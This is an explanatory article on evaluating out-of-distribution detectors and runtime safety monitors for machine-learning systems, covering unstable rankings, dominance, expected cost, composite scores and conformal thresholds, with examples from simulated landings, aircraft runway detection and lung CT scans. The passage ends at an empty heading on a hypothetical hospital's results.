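AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend from near to far objects. Unknown recall was about 14% for near objects, such as a fox when the normal classes include dogs. For the most distant group, it was about 3% with some kinds of detector and 9% with others. Because a fox looks like a dog, the program was more likely to draw a box around it, but also more likely to label it a dog. In object detection, distant objects are harder to find and near ones are harder to tell apart from familiar objects, whereas in image classification near-OOD inputs are usually considered harder.

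The new measures require complete labels, because they count an alarm on an unlabelled unknown object as a mistake. Their scores also depend on how confident the program must be before it draws a box. Lowering that threshold gives the OOD detector more objects to examine, but also more false boxes.

### Rankings that change with the training run

A ranking can also change when the OOD data stay the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, and used images of house numbers as OOD data. Classification accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. But the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds, so it could be the best or the worst of the seven detectors depending on the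 seed.

Small differences in the network's design had a similar effect. A detector based on the classifier's largest raw output had AUROCs of 70.1%, 80.1% and 89.0% on three public versions of one architecture, all with an accuracy of about 93%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, changing how the CIFAR-100 images were split into training and test sets moved every detector's AUROC by more than 10 points. By comparison, the best and second-best detectors in a large published benchmark were only 0.1 to 2.5 points apart.

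Szyc and colleagues suggest that training fixes the boundaries between the known classes but leaves a lot of freedom in how the network represents everything else. Two classifiers can label nearly every normal image the same way and still map images of house numbers to quite different parts of the feature space. Detectors that use those features varied the most, while those that use the classifier's outputs varied less.

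Drawing a different sample of images from the same OOD dataset, however, made almost no difference. A confidence interval calculated only by resampling test images would therefore miss most of the instability. Szyc and colleagues recommend averaging over seeds and the other sources of variation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a group of detectors that statistical tests cannot tell apart, rather than a single winner.

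Repeating experiments on many datasets takes a lot of work. *Cross-validation* reduces the work by dividing one dataset into several parts and testing on each part in turn. But if a detector trains on sample OOD data, ordinary cross-validation can put images of the same OOD class in both its training and test sets. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, avoid this by dividing normal and OOD data differently. Each part contains every normal class in its usual proportion, but all images of an OOD class go into a single part, so the detector never trains on an OOD class it is tested on.

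They checked whether this procedure finds the same statistically significant differences between detectors as a larger reference comparison. The best agreement was 9.86 on a scale where 10 means identical conclusions. Even with the classes kept apart, a detector can learn to recognize a dataset instead of novelty if all the OOD classes come from that dataset.

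## Do one number and several numbers pick the same detector?

Most of the papers cited so far rank detectors by a single number, such as AUROC or VUS-PR. An engineer can instead compare detectors on several measures, such as AUROC, false alarms and delay, without combining them into one score. The two approaches can lead to different choices of detector.

Detector X *dominates* detector Y if X is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those measures then has no reason to choose Y, however they weight them. The choice is harder when each detector is better on at least one measure.

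### Eight detectors on a simulated landing

OOD-RL-Bench, a benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, contains both situations. They trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings and an engine control that sticks. They tested eight detectors on 20 runs per fault. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166.

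A detector's scores can rise during a landing even if nothing is wrong, for example because the spacecraft moves differently near the ground. Comparing the scores after step 166 with earlier scores from the same run would then reward a detector for telling late steps from early ones. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled everything after step 166 in fault-free runs as faulty and computed AUROC. This no-fault baseline should be 0.5, but it was 0.812 for the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart.

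Their main measure, *matched-time AUROC*, removes the effect by comparing scores after the fault with scores at the same steps of a fault-free run with the same random seed. On this measure, the Lyapunov detector's mean AUROC over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so most of its apparent performance came from the passage of time.

The table shows each detector's mean over the nine faults. Delays are in steps, and a missed fault counts as a delay of 334, the number of steps left in the run. For FPR95, faulty steps are the positives.

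| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Delay | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 0.378 |
| Time series features (TSF) | 0.839 | 49.2 | 0.384 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 0.609 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 0.642 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 0.743 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 0.742 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 0.806 |

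PEDM predicts the spacecraft's next state from its current state and engine command, and uses the size of the prediction error as its score. It has the best AUROC but the longest delay. TSF computes statistics such as averages and slopes over the last few steps and scores how unusual they are. It has the second-best AUROC and the shortest delay, so it beats the other six detectors on both measures. PEDM and TSF also have nearly equal FPR95, far better than the rest. An engineer can therefore discard the other six without deciding how to weigh AUROC against delay.

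This holds only for the averages. When the engine control sticks, the density estimate has the highest AUROC (0.919) and the Mahalanobis distance has the shortest delay (32 steps), so TSF dominates neither of them on that fault.

PEDM owes its higher average to four faults. The last delay for TSF in this table follows from its published average and maximum:

| Fault | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, TSF | Delay, PEDM | Delay, TSF |
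|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement too large | 0.927 | 0.899 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements gradually become too large | 0.869 | 0.799 | 326 | 81 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 0.697 | 0.533 | 323 | 73 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 0.489 | 334 | 225 |

In the bottom row, PEDM ranks faulty steps somewhat better than chance but did not raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs.

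### Delays at unequal false-alarm rates

TSF's delays in the last two rows look suspicious. Its AUROCs there, 0.533 and 0.489, are close to 0.5, the level of chance, so its scores hardly differed with and without the fault. Many of its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began.

The thresholds make this likely. For most detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs. For PEDM they used the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, which makes false alarms much rarer and delays longer. Suppose the percentile is the 99th. A detector with no skill then flags one step in a hundred, and if the steps were independent, its average delay would be about 96 steps. That would be the second-shortest delay of the eight. (Neighbouring steps have similar scores, so the real wait would be longer.)

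The benchmark therefore did not compare delays at the same ARL0, the average run length to a false alarm. Its results files include how often each detector raises alarms on fault-free runs, but the published tables omit these rates. PEDM might be much faster with a lower threshold, and TSF slower with a higher one. The 223-step gap between them holds for these settings but is weak evidence about which method finds faults faster.

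PEDM's lead in AUROC is also fragile. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the severity of the first fault in the table from 0.8 to 0.1, PEDM's AUROC for it fell from 0.927 to 0.608. That drop alone would lower PEDM's mean over the nine faults by 0.035, which is equal to its lead over TSF. TSF's AUROC would presumably fall too, so PEDM might still be ahead. All the results come from one landing task and one trained program.

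Counting false alarms can show whether a fast detector has any skill. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two programs to cooperate, one of which sees the colour of a goal and sends a message that guides the other. After 20,000 rounds they changed either the reward or the colours. Three detectors applied the same statistical test to different versions of the reward per round. The table gives averages over three runs for each change:

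| Signal tested | Delay, new reward | Delay, new colours | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed reward | 104 | 52 | 298 and 300 |
| Variability of the smoothed reward | 251 | 262 | 11 and 8 |
| Raw reward | found in 1 of 3 runs | found in 1 of 3 runs | 0 and 0.3 |

No detector here is better than another on both measures, because those with shorter delays raise more false alarms. The detector that uses the smoothed reward raised 300 alarms in 20,000 rounds, or one every 67 rounds. Random alarms at that rate would have an average delay of about 67 rounds. Its delays were 104 and 52, so it may not have detected anything. The detector that uses variability raised only about one alarm per 2,000 rounds before the change, so its delays of roughly 250 rounds are far shorter than the 2,000 or so expected by chance. There were only three runs, and alarms may have been more common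 early in training, but comparing the delays with chance is more informative than the delays alone.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for detectors that reject a model's predictions when they look unsafe. They call such detectors monitors. The evaluator first decides how to score the safety of each outcome and the system's progress with its task. Then

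safety gain = average safety with the monitor − average safety without it

residual hazard = average safety with a perfect model − average safety with the monitor

availability cost = average progress without the monitor − average progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. That sum is the same for every monitor of the same model on the same data, so a monitor with a higher safety gain always has a lower residual hazard. Only two of the three measures are therefore independent.

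The sum can also be used to check published figures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares five monitors for one vision model, but in one of its comparisons the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. The sum does not depend on the monitor, so something else must differ between the rows, which makes these figures a poor basis for ranking the monitors.

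In the simplest version, every wrong prediction the monitor accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and every correct prediction it rejects as one unit of lost progress. In the earlier example of 1,000 uploads, the food app's detector flagged 80 of 100 selfies and 90 of 900 food photographs. If the app mislabels only the selfies, the safety gain is 0.08, the residual hazard is 0.02 and the availability cost is 0.09. Unlike TPR and FPR, all three depend on how common selfies are.

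The measures become more useful when errors have different consequences. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car when the camera image or the detected objects look implausible. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the vision model | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
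| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The top row shows that the monitor catches three quarters of the errors with little downside. The bottom row shows that it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80 percentage points. Driving time falls so much because a stop ends the simulated drive, so one false alarm can eliminate all the time remaining.

False alarms can reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a monitor rejects emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejects a safe site, the drone may have to land somewhere worse. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately and 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Reporting several numbers doesn't solve this problem if none of them measures the consequences that matter.

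### Monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used these measures for a vision model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They tested three monitors, alone and in combination:

- The *position monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach.
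- The *image monitor* compares brightness, saturation and two other image properties with those of the training images.
- The *network monitor* compares the vision model's internal signals with those from correct detections.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
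| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image and network | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Position and network | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The combination of position and network monitors dominates the combination of position and image monitors because it has the same safety gain and a lower availability cost. Dominance eliminates only the position and image combination, leaving seven of the eight options. The image monitor remains only because its residual hazard is 0.001 lower than the network monitor's, although its availability cost is more than twice as high.

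Costs can settle the choice. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs *r* units, the expected cost per image is

expected cost = *r* × residual hazard + availability cost.

| Cost of a miss, *r* | No monitor | Network | Position and network | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.20** | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.61 | **0.55** | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.78 |
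| 10 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1.47 | **1.36** |

Having no monitor is best if *r* is below about 1.7. The network monitor alone is best from there to 3.9, the network and position monitors together are best between 3.9 and 4.9, and all three monitors are best above 4.9. The other three undominated options are never best. An engineer who believes that a miss is at least five times as bad as a false alarm can choose all three monitors without knowing the exact ratio.

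Together, the three monitors still reject 41% of images, and the model was right about three quarters of those. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical use.

The best-scoring option also depends on how often conditions are bad. On images with heavy artificial noise, the vision model was wrong 82% of the time. The network monitor caught only 6% of these errors, while the image monitor rejected every image. With *r* = 3, the network monitor alone scores better on ordinary images than the combination of image and network monitors. If more than about 2% of images were this noisy, the combination would score better.

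### Expected cost with a delay

For a stream, the expected cost also has to include the wait before an alarm. Suppose the food app's engineer wants to detect server outages. Let π be the share of days with an outage, *D* the share of outages that the detector finds, *d* its mean delay for those outages, and *F* the average number of false alarms per day. Then

expected cost per day = π × [ (1 − *D*) × cost of a miss + *D* × *d* × cost per minute of delay ] + *F* × cost of a false alarm.

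A miss here costs $1,000 and each minute of delay costs $10. The engineer can choose between a cautious detector, J, and a sensitive one, K:

| | Detector J | Detector K |
|---|---|---|
| Outages found | 80% | 98% |
| Mean delay | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| False alarms per day | 0.02 | 0.5 |

K is better on two measures and J on the third, so neither dominates. The expected cost depends on the circumstances:

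| Outages | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost per day, J | Expected cost per day, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | $20 | $22.40 | $13.45 |
| 1 day in 100 | $20 | $4.80 | $10.69 |
| 1 day in 20 | $50 | $23.00 | $28.45 |

In each row, the engineer can choose a detector using a single number because they know what it has to represent. But that number is different in each row, so a benchmark that published only the first row's costs would mislead the engineers in the other two. If it published *D*, *d* and *F*, each engineer could calculate the cost for their own server.

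The formula does not include AUROC. AUROC helps predict how low the cost could be at a good threshold, but 0.035 of AUROC can't be converted into steps of delay. An engineer therefore can't calculate from OOD-RL-Bench's published tables whether PEDM or TSF would cost less. The calculation requires each detector's false-alarm rate, the share of faults it finds and its mean delay, all at the same threshold.

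An average cost may also be the wrong objective when a single miss could be catastrophic. The engineer might instead set a maximum miss rate and choose the detector with the lowest average cost among those that stay within it.

### When the costs are unknown

Engineers can often estimate costs only roughly. If outages happen on one day in twenty, K is cheaper than J as long as a false alarm costs less than about $39. An estimate of $10 to $30 is therefore enough to choose K, but with an estimate of $20 to $60, either detector could be cheaper.

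Without any estimate, an engineer can use the numbers only to rule out dominated detectors. To choose among the rest, the engineer has to set a priority and should state it. If the priority is "at most one false alarm in ten days", the choice is J, and if it is "find at least 95% of outages", the choice is K. For the aircraft, the network monitor has the lowest residual hazard if the availability cost must stay below 0.10, and the position and network monitors together have the lowest if it may reach 0.25. These limits also imply something about costs, but engineers and regulators may find the limits easier to discuss than the cost of a missed runway.

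Dominance rules out fewer detectors as the number of measures grows, because each new measure is another chance for a weak detector to be better at something. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested ten detectors on five datasets of sensor and server records. They measured effectiveness by VUS-ROC, efficiency by running time and size, and robustness by VUS-ROC after adding noise, removing sensors or shifting the data in time. Four of the ten detectors illustrate the results:

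| Detector | VUS-ROC, clean data | VUS-ROC, noisy data | Noisy ÷ clean | Time per sample (ms) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG-MSD | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.95 | 0.129 | 3.32 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| TimesNet | 0.600 | 0.602 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| Linear autoregression | 0.550 | 0.555 | 1.01 | 0.005 | under 0.01 |

On effectiveness, robustness and time per sample, the LSTM autoencoder dominates seven of the other nine detectors, including TimesNet. This leaves three candidates: CCG-MSD for accuracy, linear autoregression for speed and the LSTM autoencoder in between. If the number of parameters also counts, TimesNet becomes a candidate again because it is smaller than the LSTM autoencoder. The difference in size matters on a device with very little memory but hardly at all on a server.

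The fourth column is the *retention ratio*, a common measure of robustness. Linear autoregression has the best ratio in the table, although it is the weakest detector on both clean and noisy data. Noise doesn't lower its score because it had little skill to begin with, and a detector that ignored its input would have a ratio of exactly 1. CCG-MSD's score drops more, but it is still the most accurate detector under noise. Wei and colleagues therefore rank robustness by the score on the perturbed data rather than by the retention ratio.

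The ten detectors rank in nearly the same order on perturbed data as on clean data (a correlation of about 0.94), so the robustness score mostly repeats the effectiveness score. The ratio of the two scores does measure how much a detector deteriorates, and readers can calculate it if a paper reports both.

Training the detectors on one dataset and testing them on another provided more new information. Wei and colleagues' own detector, CCG-MSD, had the highest average on the datasets it was trained for but the lowest of all ten detectors on the others (0.533). The comparison is rough because the detectors adapted to the new sensors in different ways, but it would be useful to an engineer who plans to move a detector between systems.

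### The case for one number

Ranking detectors by one number makes the final choice of a detector easy to explain and repeat. Automatic tuning also needs one number, because a program that tries thousands of settings has to pick the better of any two results. If it has to balance two measures, it can return only a list of settings where neither measure can be improved without worsening the other, and a person still has to choose from the list.

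Saberi Khomami and Vassileva faced this choice when they set the parameters of their variability detector. With one setting, the detector found the colour change after 142 rounds and raised 44 alarms before the change. With another, it took 262 rounds and raised 8 earlier alarms. They chose the slower setting as a balance between speed and stability. That is reasonable, but they don't say how much extra delay they would accept to avoid one alarm. They also compared the settings on the same three runs they used for the main result, so that result may be slightly too favourable.

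Using one number also leaves researchers less room to choose a flattering metric. Suppose a paper compares a new detector with an equally good old one on five unrelated metrics. The new detector has a 97% chance of winning on at least one by luck (1 − 0.5⁵). Real metrics are related, so the true chance is lower, but papers that highlight whichever metric came out best will still report too many improvements.

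However, the protection comes from choosing the metric in advance, since a researcher who reports a single number could still have computed AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 and picked the best one. Naming a main metric before the experiment and reporting the others beside it gives the same protection without hiding any results.

The other numbers help people with different needs choose between detectors, such as two that have the same AUROC but different error rates at the threshold in use. They also help an engineer decide what to fix. For example, PEDM and the Lyapunov detector have similar delays, but only PEDM has an AUROC high enough for a lower threshold to help much.

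### Hidden weights in composite scores

A *composite score* merges several measures into one number, usually by averaging or multiplying them. If the score improves whenever any measure improves, it cannot rank a dominated detector above the one that dominates it. In OOD-RL-Bench, every such combination of AUROC and delay therefore puts either PEDM or TSF first, depending on the weights.

Suppose a benchmark converts delay to a score between 0 and 1, calculated as 1 − delay/334, and averages it with AUROC. With equal weights, PEDM gets 0.53 and TSF gets 0.85. TSF wins unless AUROC has more than 95% of the weight, so the choice of detector hardly depends on the weights here. But it does depend on the divisor, which also affects how much delay counts. If the benchmark divided delay by 10,000 steps instead, the delay scores would be 0.97 for PEDM and 0.995 for TSF, and PEDM would win the equally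 weighted average by 0.923 to 0.917.

Equal weights can also seem neutral while implying an absurd trade-off. Scoring the aircraft monitors by safety gain minus availability cost treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and by this score the best option is to have no monitor.

Including related measures in an average also shifts the weights. AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 all measure aspects of how well a detector separates faulty steps from normal ones. Averaging these three with delay gives separation three quarters of the weight, even if nobody decided it was three times as important as speed.

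Many composites first rescale each measure so that the worst detector gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weights then depend on which detectors are in the comparison. With all eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, rescaling AUROC and delay and averaging them gives these results for two of the dominated ones:

| Detectors in the comparison | Density estimate | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.55 | 0.57 |
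| Without Lyapunov divergence and CUSUM | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks above the density estimate in the full comparison. Removing two other detectors with AUROCs near chance reverses that order, although the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the density estimate haven't changed. The two weak detectors had stretched the range of AUROCs, which made the density estimate's AUROC advantage look small. A researcher could reverse this ranking, even by accident, by adding a poor baseline. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because the cost of a false alarm or a minute's delay doesn't depend on which other detectors are in the table.

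## What should an evaluation do and report?

An engineer who knows how much harm each kind of mistake does can choose the detector with the lowest expected harm. But this choice relies on estimated error rates, which will be too favourable if the engineer picks the threshold after seeing the test results.

An invented hospital that uses a program to outline lung tumours in CT scans can illustrate them. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, and many of these systems run with little monitoring. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, name two common failures. The image archive may send the program a scan of another part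 of the body, or the scan may show another chest disease that resembles a tumour, such as a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). On such scans, their program usually outlined a tumour that wasn't there.

### State what the alarm triggers

The hospital processes 100 scans a day, and about one of them is out of scope. After an alarm, the hospital holds the scan until a technician checks it. The technician can check six scans a day, which leaves room for five false alarms, so the target FPR is 5%. The hospital estimates that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, because a doctor may act on the wrong outline.

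### Choose the target

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* recommends scoring detectors on whether they discard wrong predictions, not on whether they detect novel inputs. The detector should reject the hospital's out-of-scope scans under either criterion, since any tumour outline on a kidney scan is wrong. The criteria differ when the program correctly outlines a lung tumour on a scan from a new scanner. The hospital counts that scan as normal. It also counts scans with badly outlined lung tumours as normal, because a doctor checks those outlines anyway, and it states in its report that the detector isn't meant to find them.

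For a monitor that watches a stream, the engineer also has to list the changes the monitor should ignore. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, give the example of a skin-lesion classifier whose patients differ in age at different times of day. The classifier works for patients of all ages, but a strict test for any change would keep raising alarms.

### Separate the data

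Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, divide normal data into four parts: one to fit the detector, one to calibrate it, one to compare candidates and one for the final test. The hospital does the same and keeps all scans of a patient in one part:

| Part | Normal scans | Out-of-scope scans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 20 | 20 abdominal |
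| Comparing candidates | 100 | 50 abdominal |
| Calibration | 200 | none |
| Test | 600, from 200 patients | 100 abdominal, 100 with pulmonary embolism |

Twenty scans of each kind were enough to train Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector. The hospital uses the pulmonary embolism scans only for testing, because a detector often does better on kinds of OOD data it has already seen.

### Fix the threshold

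*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from normal scores alone. For a new scan with score *s* and *n* calibration scores, the engineer computes

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1)

and raises an alarm if *p* is at most the target FPR. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply this p-value to OOD detection. (Their printed definition has the inequality the wrong way round, but a later formula in the paper agrees with this one.)

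With 200 calibration scores and a target of 5%, a scan triggers an alarm if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. A new normal scan is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and it triggers an alarm in ten of them, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, or 4.98%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets its OOD threshold by the same rule, written as the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest of *n* calibration scores, where α is the target. For the hospital, that is the 191st smallest score, 0.62.

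The 4.98% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. It has only one, and if those 200 scans happen to score low, the FPR will stay too high for as long as the threshold is in use. The FPR that a calibration set really produces follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution. Its standard deviation is 1.5 points, and it exceeds 5% about 45% of the time. Novello and colleagues checked this kind of prediction on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the spread matched. More calibration data narrows it:

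| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the FPR | Range containing 95% of FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 2.4–8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.7–6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6–5.4% |

A stronger guarantee keeps the FPR within the target for, say, 90% of the calibration sets that could be drawn. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a threshold that meets it. With 200 scores, the threshold has to rise from the tenth-highest to the sixth-highest, which lowers the average FPR to 3.0%. The detector then misses more positives, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) also notes. The hospital keeps the tenth-highest score as its threshold, because an extra false alarm or two a day is only a nuisance.

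Neither guarantee limits the miss rate. A detector that assigned random scores would also have an FPR of 5%, but its TPR would be only 5%. Both guarantees require the calibration scans and later normal scans to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new scanner can violate this assumption and invalidate the threshold. The guarantees also apply to normal scans as a whole, so the FPR can be much higher for one group of patients.

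Misfiled scans in the calibration set have the opposite effect. Suppose six of the 200 scans are abdominal and have the six highest scores. The tenth-highest score is then the fourth-highest of the 194 normal ones, and the average FPR falls to 4/195, or 2.1%. The hospital gets fewer false alarms than planned, but more misses. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination makes the p-values too large.

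### Run the test once

The engineer now runs the detector on the test scans with the threshold at 0.62. If the engineer then adjusts the threshold because the results are disappointing, those scans have become calibration data, and the engineer needs new test scans for the final figures.

The engineer also has to decide in advance what to do with inputs the detector cannot score. In four of the abdominal scans, the program outlines nothing, so the detector has no region to examine. The hospital follows Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, who give such a scan the highest possible score and flag it.

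An evaluation should report which cases it could not sensibly score. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) looked for faults in 24 components of a simulated decision-making program at three levels of demand. In 17 of the 72 combinations, the program used the component too rarely for a comparison. They report these combinations as not evaluated, rather than as having no fault.

### Work out the uncertainty

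The detector flags 27 of the 600 normal test scans, an FPR of 4.5%. The scans come from 200 patients, with three scans each, and the 27 flagged scans are all the scans of nine patients. Counting patients instead of scans gives 9 out of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 8.4%. Treating the scans as independent would give a narrower interval, 3.0% to 6.5%.

When the scans of one patient agree only partly, as is usual, the engineer can draw 200 patients at random with replacement, keep all the scans of each, and recompute the FPR. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the FPR. To compare two detectors, the engineer computes the difference between their FPRs in each repetition.

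The unit to resample depends on the claim. For a program that acts in an environment, neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the unit is at least the whole episode and can be larger. Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes but resampled only 20 components, since more episodes with the same component reveal little about other components. They warn that intervals from so few units may be too narrow. For a claim about new kinds of out-of-scope scan, the unit is the kind of scan or the dataset. The hospital has tested only two kinds, too few for a useful interval, so it reports each separately.

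Resampling also fails if there are no false alarms, because every repetition then gives an FPR of zero. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent normal inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Zhu and Chang found no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Counting each demand level separately gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but that treats results for the same component at different levels as independent.

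An engineer needs about 3,000 normal inputs with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one, to show that an FPR is below 0.1%. Setting a conformal threshold for that target takes at least 999 calibration inputs. With fewer, *p* can't get low enough for the detector to raise an alarm.

AUROC is uncertain too. Novello and colleagues propose a *conformal AUROC*, which replaces the measured FPR at each threshold with a higher upper bound. With a chosen probability, such as 99%, the true FPR does not exceed its bound at any threshold. On OpenOOD, this correction usually lowers AUROC by 1 to 2 points. For the largest-probability detector on CIFAR-10 and near-OOD images, AUROC falls from 87.7% to 86.6%.

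This correction accounts only for the sampling of normal images, not for the choice of OOD images or the training seed, which can matter far more. It also lowers most detectors' scores by similar amounts, so it doesn't show whether one detector is better than another.

### Where published recommendations conflict

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They want hospitals to monitor with two-sample tests with stated error rates, and to report the thresholds and the largest drop in performance they would tolerate. They also want hospitals to look for patient groups in which performance has dropped, since an average over all patients can hide the drop.

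The test by Dolin and colleagues for a drop in performance has the same kind of null hypothesis as the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, that any drop is within the tolerated amount. Dolin and colleagues call their test useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but a hospital with too little data would also pass it. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, the tolerated drop is 5 points, and the hospital labels 50 recent scans. Even if the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly, the test detects the drop only about 19% of the time at a significance level of 0.05. A test meant to demonstrate that performance has held should have the null hypothesis that performance has dropped by *more* than the tolerated amount.

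They also object to conformal monitoring because data from the same period, site or treatment are related, which violates exchangeability. But their own tests assume that data within each period are independent, which implies exchangeability if nothing has changed between periods. The objection therefore applies to their tests too.

Papers also disagree about whether an alarm is a mistake when the data have changed without any fault. Zhu and Chang's shift detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 fault-free batches, a false-alarm rate of 64% if all of those alarms count as false. The counts at the three levels of demand were 15 of 15, 0 of 15 and 14 of 15, and only the middle level matched the detector's reference data. Zhu and Chang regard the alarms as appropriate signs that the reference data should be updated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* instead counts an alarm as a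 mistake if the prediction it discards was correct.

Dolin and colleagues first test for a change in the data, and test for a drop in performance only if they find one. This separates the two questions, but if the first test detects 60% of harmful shifts, the whole procedure can detect at most 60%. An evaluation should report separate alarm rates for unchanged data, harmless shifts and harmful shifts.

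Researchers also disagree about how cautious false-alarm estimates should be. Novello and colleagues want estimates that are unlikely to understate the FPR, which suits certification. Cobb and Van Looveren want the false-alarm rate to be close to the one the engineer asked for. They found that detectors with thresholds taken from one-off tests can raise false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the stated limit, which makes them worse at detecting real changes. Reporting both the limit and the measured rate would show how much the caution reduces detection.

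Zhu and Chang reject an overall pass-or-fail verdict because it could let good coverage make up for too many false alarms. Dolin and colleagues use tests that give yes-or-no answers, but they suggest that future work show the trade-offs among false alarms, delay, labelling effort and detail about patient groups.

### Do regulators prescribe metrics?

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists OOD detection and drift monitoring as research projects but names no required metric or minimum score. FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* offers tools for areas that still lack standards and states that the agency has not evaluated whether they suit any specific use.

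FDA researchers have worked on *AIM-CU*, an optional tool that applies CUSUM to the performance of clinical AI. It uses two of the metrics for streams, false-alarm rate and detection delay. The user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the program calculates the CUSUM settings and the expected delay for a given change in performance. Prathapan, a fellow at the FDA, presented it in 2025.

EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, has issued guidance for machine learning, and *CoDANN II*, by EASA and Daedalean, covers OOD data in its chapter on safety assessment. Novello, Prudent and colleagues report that several certification authorities consider OOD detection an essential step. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also treat it as part of demonstrating safety. However, a call for a detector does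 not specify how to score it. These documents also do not establish whether the EU AI Act or a standard from ISO/IEC, NIST or CEN-CENELEC prescribes a metric.

### The hospital's results

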